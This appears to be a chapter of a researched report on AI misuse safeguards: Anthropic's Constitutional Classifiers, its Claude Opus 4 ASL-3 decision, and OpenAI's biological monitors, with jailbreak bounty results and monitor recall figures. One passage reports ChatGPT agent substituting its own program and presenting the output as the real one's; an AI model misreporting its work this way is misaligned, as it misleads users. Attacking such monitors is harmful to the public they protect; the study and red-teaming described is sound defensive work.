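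The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system, which gives firmer evidence of what the classifiers add. Refusal training alone lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without classifiers because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filter.

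### A usable version and a public demonstration

The later version in the same paper is a different system, so its results should not be combined with those of the bounty. It covers only chemical weapons, has a much longer list of allowed content and uses classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic tested it with machine-written attacks instead of human attackers, and the rise in blocked attacks from 14% to over 95% comes from this test. The attacks included types of disguise absent from the training data, but they were fixed in advance, whereas a person can change tactics after a refusal.

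In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Sharma and colleagues note was not a statistically significant increase. These classifiers covered a narrower range of content than the bounty's CBRN rules. When the researchers applied the improved training to those broader rules, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

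The average over all traffic also understates refusals in chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of everyday chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions called GPQA, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry. Specialists doing legitimate work were thus the people most likely to be blocked by mistake, a problem that recurred in biology with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

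Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% rise in running costs from Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Both classifiers used the same small model, so about 97% of the extra computation went into processing what users had sent. Nearly all of that input was ordinary requests, so the later savings came from a cheaper way to check harmless traffic.

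From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by filters for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Sharma and colleagues reported on 13 February that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, spending about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It announced $30,000 in prizes two days into the contest and eventually paid the four winners $55,000.

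The public attackers therefore succeeded with roughly as much effort as the bounty hunters had spent without success on the prototype. The two contests are not strictly comparable, since the questions differed and the demonstration gave participants automatic grades throughout. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers. It expected that some universal jailbreaks would exist, but that the classifiers would make them take much more work to find.

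### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues described a second generation, Constitutional Classifiers++. They wrote that the first generation's computing demands and refusals had limited its use in real products. They had also attacked it further and found it weaker than the bounty results had suggested.

In the new tests, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts on a first-generation system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and participants reported that finding one took 27 hours on average.

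The first improvement was to judge the reply together with the question, because some replies look harmless on their own. An exchange classifier checks the user's message, then reads the reply alongside it as the main model writes. Against this version, participants found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and the only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. But the system cost 50% more to run than the old one because a larger model now read the replies.

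To offset the cost, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one, so if running the large classifier on every exchange would cost $100, the cascade's first stage costs about $33 and its second about $10. Better software and newer models reduced the cost further, and the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

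Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the cascade and found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in this system with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

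The last step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written so far. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

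The probe scores every token, but Cunningham, Wei and their co-authors changed the loss to correct a fault in the 2025 approach. Two replies can begin with the same harmless sentence, and only one of them may turn dangerous later. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The new loss weights each token by how strongly the probe suspects harm at that point:

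$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger the filter, and $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the scores at three points in a reply are −3, −2 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 5%, 12% and 95%. The weights are then 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. Because the third score gets nearly all the weight, the loss is small if the reply is harmful and large if it is harmless. A large loss for a single false alarm suits a live filter, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

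In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe. Combining them helps because a probe and a separate classifier fail on the same attacks less often than two separate classifiers do. However, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

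The results for the four systems were as follows.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

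The vulnerability counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been exactly as easy to break as the first generation, a split at least this favourable would still have occurred by chance about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a result that would occur by chance about one time in twenty. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading checklists and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find, which strengthens the case for the newer filters, but they make the exact rates hard to compare.

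The computation figures are more reliable, although Anthropic has used several baselines. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four. Relative to the first-generation system in the same table, the reduction is about 29-fold. The 1% of extra computation that Anthropic reports is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as a fall of 87% from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure came from a small sample and a filter for chemical weapons alone. The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than that of the first-generation CBRN system in the table, and slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs. The biggest improvement between 2025 and 2026 was a reduction in the computation needed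 to run the classifiers.

US and UK government testers have also found weaknesses in versions of these classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The institute also found that the expert time needed for a biological jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A determined expert can still get through, but the novices that Anthropic's threshold is about are less likely to have the skill or patience.

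### What a cheap filter changes

A misuse classifier brings in no revenue, and if it prevents an attack, nobody will know. The company pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never have used its product. Amodei calls this a classic problem of negative externalities. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers, even though all of them would be safer if everyone kept them.

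The less a filter costs, the less a company gains by switching it off. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, a filter that adds 23.7% costs $237 million a year, and an executive under pressure to cut prices would see it as an obvious saving. A filter that adds 1% costs $10 million, which is probably less than the damage to the company's reputation if the public learned that it had switched the filter off. Switching it off would still save money, but even a modest commitment to safety can now outweigh that saving.

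The 1% figure does not hold for every product. In the same month, Amodei put the share at close to 5% for some models. It depends partly on the price of the main model, because the same second-stage classifier makes up more of the total cost when that model is cheap. Companies competing to offer the cheapest models therefore have the most to gain from leaving the filter out.

Other developers can also build cheap filters, so cost is a weaker reason for not using them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper puts the cost of checking every exchange with a comparably capable model at up to double the normal running cost. A probe that consulted a language model only when its own result was uncertain made fewer errors than the language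 model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. Like Anthropic's researchers, Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of determined attackers, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the filter.

Computing is only part of the expense. A probe reads the activations of one model, so the company has to train a new one for each release. It also has to pay people to attack the system and engineers to fix the weaknesses they find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the AI Security Institute attributes the gains in resistance to this kind of investment. Differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. A company could save money by stopping this work while keeping its classifiers running. Its product would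 not visibly change, so outsiders would find this much harder to notice than the removal of the classifiers.

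## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its Constitutional Classifiers, the first time it had applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. It wrote that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold for ASL-3.

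### Warning signs and a choice made in advance

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also outlined non-binding plans for meeting ASL-3. It expected to combine live classifiers with offline monitoring, quick fixes for new jailbreaks and different levels of access for different users. All four were in place in May 2025.

Anthropic saw warning signs in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model was far enough from the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but that reaching this conclusion took more work than usual. Staff tested six versions from different stages of development. The early results were hard to interpret, so the team that ran the tests and the team that critiqued them argued over the results for several rounds. People who used the model did somewhat better on stand-in weapons tasks.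 Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3, and it sped up its work on classifiers.

After that launch, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before the policy required them and expected to need practice running them. It also had a commercial reason to prepare, because the policy barred Anthropic from selling a model that needed ASL-3 until the safeguards were ready, and Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year. "We really don't want to impact customers," Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME earlier that May, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

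A low score on the tests of Opus 4 would probably not have kept the classifiers off at launch, because Anthropic had already chosen to use them. The results mattered more for deciding whether Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 and whether Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, could stay at ASL-2.

### The trial of planning help

Most of Anthropic's tests could only rule out a dangerous ability. Tests that can confirm one are harder to run because they usually involve people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having run such a test.

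In that trial, outside contractors working in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with research tools and no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing each Claude group's average by the control group's. This came to 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

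Anthropic had judged in advance that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 limit, but the company considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

This was a sensible way to read the trial, which was small and too imprecise to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 average. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way for both averages. If the true averages lie within those margins, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 times (50% against 38%) to 6.3 times (76% against 12%).

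In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the upper limit may have been impossible to reach. Five times 25% is 125%, so a model could have reached the level of significant risk only if the rubric allowed scores above 100%. Anthropic did not publish the rubric or explain where the limits came from. It gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative limit, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too.

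The measured uplift also depends on the rubric. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, gives that model's uplift as about 2.1 times. Under the updated rubric that Deloitte used for Opus 4, it was 1.53 times, so the gain over the control group was about half as large. Comparing models graded on the same rubric is therefore more informative than any single number, and under the updated rubric Opus 4 was well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

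### The other tests, and why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic also tested the models working alone, with software tools, on long virology tasks it had developed with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations. The tasks covered the design work and laboratory protocols involved in acquiring a virus. A score below 50% would rule out the ability of concern, a score above 80% would count as evidence of it, and a score in between would require further evaluation.

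| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over the control group | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
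| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The 83% on the first virology task was the strongest single result against Opus 4, because it passed the rule-in level. Specialists from Deloitte, who questioned the model over three days, also found substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. But both they and Anthropic noted large gaps, and the specialists thought the model's critical errors would have prevented many people from succeeding.

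Other tests did little to distinguish the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images. Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on the 33 questions about biological weapons, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. In another test, no model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4 had improved mainly at long tasks and at using tools. Since Anthropic was worried about help with long processes, it was reasonable to give those results more weight than the quiz scores.

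Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because it had improved much less than Opus 4. Its uplift was close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Deloitte's specialists found the two models similar, and it scored lower than the older model on the virology questions with images. But this evidence mainly shows that Sonnet 4 resembled a model Anthropic had already cleared. Both of its scores on the long virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own scheme calls for more evaluation. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome.

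Critics doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold, and the middle-zone scores give them some support. "Cannot rule out" is a matter of degree, and Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently even though neither had scored low enough on the same test.

The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, which for biological risks applies to models that could help state weapons programmes. All the models scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks, and outside testing suggested that Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts much help with new weapons. The evidence on other weapons was more limited. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis from the British and American government institutes. The US nuclear security agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks but did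 not publish the results.

None of this proves that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that any model could. Written tests and planning exercises leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same tests left the danger plausible.

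### What Anthropic switched on

The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers initially covered only biological ones. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was concentrating on the worst of these, such as those that could cause a pandemic, and was not trying to block help with every biological weapon that could kill.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, presents the evidence that the system was good enough. The policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that one could read the policy more strictly, as also covering unlikely paths or requiring safeguards that never fail, but argued that the burden would be too great for the benefit.

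In automated tests before the release, the classifiers blocked every prompt or reply from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts to disguise 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. They blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from the earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. But all these attacks were known in advance. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers might be easier to break than those in the public demonstration of February 2025, because they were smaller and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

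The company therefore worked hard to find and fix failures. Slower classifiers searched past conversations for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. Outside firms monitored public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. A continuing bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The four people who broke the public demonstration had averaged about 50 hours each, so the top reward would come to $520 an hour for a similar effort. By the launch, the bounty had uncovered one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed after paying $25,000 for it.

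When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and trains a new classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, using the first half for training. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took less than an hour to make and one or two hours to test, but deploying it could take days. The method also made the filter more likely to block harmless work. On one set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

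Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would allow up to 73 days of exposure a year, which sounds high for a system described as robust. The exposure is less worrying if an attacker needs help for weeks or months, because each repair would interrupt the project and force the attacker to look for another jailbreak. The risk is much greater if someone could get a good plan in an afternoon and carry it out alone. Anthropic considered this less likely, though it was not confident, and accepted that its protection was weaker in such cases.

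Even a working jailbreak may not give an attacker the model's full capability. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search tools, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better. The jailbreak got past the filter but seems to have made the model's answers worse. Anthropic cautioned that it had tested only one jailbreak and that others might degrade the answers less.

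Some customers need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic could exempt an organisation after manually checking that it was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic continued to monitor these customers and could turn the classifiers back on. A separate gap in coverage, involving contractors, became known later.

ASL-3 also requires protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filter. Anthropic describes more than 100 new security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that store the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. About 5.2% of employees worked on security, within the 5%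 to 10% expected under the standard. The company did not claim to be protected against state attackers who specifically targeted it.

### The backpedalling dispute

Critics argued within a day of the release that Anthropic had kept its promises partly by changing them. Their clearest example was a promise in the 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. This was meant to ensure that Anthropic knew what the next dangers were, and how to test for them, before it built models that might come close to posing them. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had broad ASL-4 capability thresholds but not the detailed warning tests included in the original promise.

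A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, ASL labels had referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer promised to define each set that far ahead. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy included thresholds for the next level. On a narrow reading, the old promise might not yet have applied, because the company had never determined that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. But the critics were right that Anthropic had dropped a substantive commitment. In February 2026, the company acknowledged that it had intentionally left the levels from ASL-4 upwards "largely undefined". It had disclosed the change only in a marked-up copy of the policy, not in its public summary of revisions.

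Critics were harsher about the change to the security standard eight days before the launch, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its public log, but the exclusion also covered insiders who could only request temporary access to the systems that process the model's weights, and nobody outside the company knew how many employees that was. Critics argued that if Anthropic had needed the revision to comply, it might have been in breach of the old version when it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3. They conceded that it could have stayed within the rules by using temporary measures.

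Anthropic said that theft contributes little to the danger from novices making weapons. This is plausible for the biological threshold, since a person who needs a chatbot's help with laboratory work is unlikely to recruit an engineer at an AI company, but it does not explain why the change came so late. The wording was also open to dispute. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a later LessWrong post, argues that "insiders" means Anthropic's own staff, in which case the exclusion would not cover employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

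Both complaints stem from Anthropic judging its own compliance. An internal team critiques the evidence, then the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide which level a model needs, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the results. Anthropic also brought in outside specialists and shared its complete assessment with its testing partners, but none of them could overrule the decision. Perrigo noted that breaking the policy carries no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation.

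Perrigo also called the launch the policy's first real test and wrote that Anthropic had so far kept to it. The evidence supports this on the central promise. The company could have pointed to an uplift below 2.8 times and released Opus 4 under ASL-2, and few outsiders could have objected. It used its discretion cautiously, accepting extra computing costs and some blocked customers.

The May 2025 decision was a fairly easy test of the policy, though, because Anthropic had started building the safeguards early enough to have them ready and never had to hold back a finished model while competitors sold theirs. The decision shows that the policy could get a company to prepare for a danger nobody had yet seen, but not whether it would have stopped a release if the preparations had failed.

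### Whether Opus 4 ever crossed the threshold

Anthropic said when it launched Opus 4 that it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3. By August 2025 its focus had moved to the next level, ASL-4. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, published with an updated version of the model, first lists tests meant to rule out ASL-4 and describes its automated ASL-3 tests as "additional".

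In February 2026, Anthropic was still uncertain, even after a large laboratory trial that it had supported. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in place throughout, continued to improve them, and described their cost to the company as reasonable.

Anthropic did not confirm or rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 capability threshold. It also changed the policy under which the answer would have mattered most. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. By then Anthropic was selling stronger models, and a finding that Opus 4 had been below the threshold would have given it little reason to remove the classifiers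 from them.

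## OpenAI's biological safeguards from o3 to ChatGPT agent, April to July 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added a new biological monitor to its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, although it judged that they did not need one. They were the first models it assessed under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group placed both below the High threshold in biology, so the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. However, OpenAI wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, and its case for releasing that model depended on the safeguards working.

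### A monitor for models below the threshold

The evidence about o3's biological risk was mixed. With its refusal training removed, the model could assemble information about every stage of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered this a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. On questions about why a laboratory procedure had failed, only one of the tested versions beat the 42% median score of scientists with doctorates, and it did so by one point. OpenAI later lowered that version's score after further work to remove answers the model could have looked up.

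The monitor is a reasoning model that reads a conversation and can block the reply. OpenAI tested it by simulating how it would have handled 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe during about 1,000 hours of trying to get dangerous biological help. The monitor missed four in the simulation, for a recall (the share of unsafe conversations it catches) of 98.7%.

OpenAI acknowledged that this test did not simulate adaptive attacks, in which a person who gets blocked tries something else. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 53 attempts. A skilled attacker who learned from each refusal might need fewer. OpenAI relied on human reviewers to notice people who kept trying. The test also contained only unsafe conversations, so it did not measure how much harmless biology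 the monitor would block.

### The June statement and the decision on ChatGPT agent

In its 18 June 2025 statement that rejected waiting for a biological attack, OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach High capability in biology. It conceded that its assessments rested on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons and could not predict real misuse with certainty. The company was investing in laboratory studies with novices but putting safeguards in place without waiting for the results. Because OpenAI was arguing for acting on a plausible danger, no particular test score could refute its argument.

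By then OpenAI ran monitors on all its products that used its strongest models. It had also found red teaming in biology difficult, because few people are both good at breaking safeguards and able to judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous. For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI therefore paired experienced red teamers with virologists.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It combined a research tool that reads many web sources with a tool that operates a browser, and it could also run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence of danger because the agent was slightly better than earlier models that were already close to the threshold. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model past the threshold.

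This reasoning is sound. Suppose models become dangerous at around 60 points on some test, nobody knows the exact number, and each new model scores three points more than the last. A company that waits for an obvious jump will pass 60 without noticing, so it has to act while the evidence is still unclear. However, the same reasoning would have justified acting one model earlier or later, so it explains why OpenAI acted but not why it acted in July rather than April.

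OpenAI's own tests showed little difference between the agent and o3. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. On questions about failed laboratory procedures, it scored higher than all of them but below the median expert. On a test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work, all the models scored above 63%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile, but none reached 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned.

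### What the outside experts found

Manual testing of the agent gave the clearest signs of new ability. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version with no refusal training. They judged it about as capable as o3 on tasks that depend on knowledge and reasoning, and better on those that require finding and combining many sources.

SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions whose answers lie in a single publication or must be pieced together from several. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. Because SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, the result shows that the agent could do something new, but not how much better it was overall. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 typically failed.

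Two virologists from SecureBio also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. It cited obscure papers more accurately than earlier models did, and it could handle a request for background, experimental design and practical advice in a single exchange. It also had obvious faults. When it could not install a protein-design program, it wrote a substitute and presented the output as the real program's.

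OpenAI separately invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent without its safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged it close to a specialist on questions that needed only knowledge, and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. But they expected it to help mainly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still lack practical skill and judgment, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. They worried about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these obstacles.

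The High threshold concerns novices, so this evidence is only loosely related to it. It is better evidence that the agent would help people with some training, a danger that OpenAI had identified separately and also tried to prevent before the launch. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's argument for taking the risk from novices seriously too. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought that the agent could narrow the gap in knowledge without safeguards, but he did not claim that it could supply the skills.

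OpenAI also checked whether ChatGPT agent reached the higher, Critical level. Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, found that the agent could summarize published research on modifying dangerous organisms, but added little beyond existing resources for designing a new and workable threat.

### Three categories of biology and several layers of defence

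OpenAI based the safeguards on a detailed study of how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. OpenAI and outside experts broke the process into steps and looked for the critical ones, meaning those that an attacker cannot easily skip, that many kinds of attacker share, and where an AI model could help most. OpenAI then sorted biological content into three categories, which determine what the model may answer and what the filters block.

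| Category | What it covers | Public version | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Refused | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Useful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating organism or virus, including for vaccines | General answers only | Detailed answers |
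| Low-risk dual use | Scientific explanations and overviews | Answered | Answered |

The middle category causes most of the difficulty, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same laboratory advice. OpenAI's general rule is to give the public overviews that an expert can use but leave out the detail a novice would need. The trusted access programme, which the company was still building in July, would lift this restriction for vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence.

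OpenAI trained the agent to follow these rules and added a two-tier filter that covers all of its traffic. A fast classifier checks whether content is about biology. If it is, the classifier passes it to a reasoning monitor, which categorizes it and decides whether the user may see it. Anthropic's 2026 cascade saves computing power in much the same way, but OpenAI's first tier checks only the topic, not whether the content is harmful. Recognizing biology is easier than judging harm, and an attacker has to disguise the whole subject to get past the classifier, but a great deal of innocent biology also reaches the monitor.

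The account review behind the filter also looks for people who return under a new account after a ban. OpenAI tested the review on two days of red-team traffic. The review put every active red teamer in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging, but people who ask for dangerous material all day are easy to spot, and the test could not measure how the review would handle a patient attacker who asked a few careful questions a week.

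A separate team fixes weaknesses as they emerge. It monitors social media and the agent's traffic for jailbreaks, and it runs a bug bounty for selected researchers. To succeed, a researcher has to complete a series of steps with one jailbreaking strategy, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks.

### How much the layers catch

OpenAI published each tier's recall and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct.

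| Tier | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology of any kind | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The classifier's modest precision does little harm, because a false alarm only sends a harmless conversation to the monitor. The monitor's mistakes, however, affect users directly. On its test set, about 35 of every 100 conversations it flagged were acceptable. The set was full of borderline cases, so the share is probably lower for ordinary users, but OpenAI gave no rate of wrongly blocked conversations in everyday traffic. The company said it had favoured recall and would sometimes block safe uses.

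Recall was 83.8%, compared with 98.7% for the o3 monitor three months earlier, but the test had changed, so the two figures can't be used to judge whether the monitor had improved. The test now included jailbreaks that had fooled a previous version of the monitor, along with the hardest calls between high-risk and low-risk biology.

OpenAI tested the agent on hard prompts written by experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates. The trained model alone responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. At that rate, 1,000 such prompts would produce 121 unsafe replies. Roughly, the topic classifier would flag about 116 of these as biology, and the monitor would block about 97 of the 116. Together the two tiers would catch about 80% of the unsafe replies (0.960 × 0.838), leaving 24, or about 2.4% of the prompts.

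This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the three rates on three different sets of material. It measured the classifier's recall on a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, where the biology the classifier misses may be marginal, such as a passing mention of a houseplant. The classifier might catch almost every detailed request about a virus. The multiplication also assumes that a prompt that gets past the trained model is no more likely than any other to get past the filter, but a well-disguised prompt may well get past both. If the rates held for these prompts, the share getting through could be anywhere from zero to 12.1%, depending on how the failures overlap.

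### Attempts to break the system

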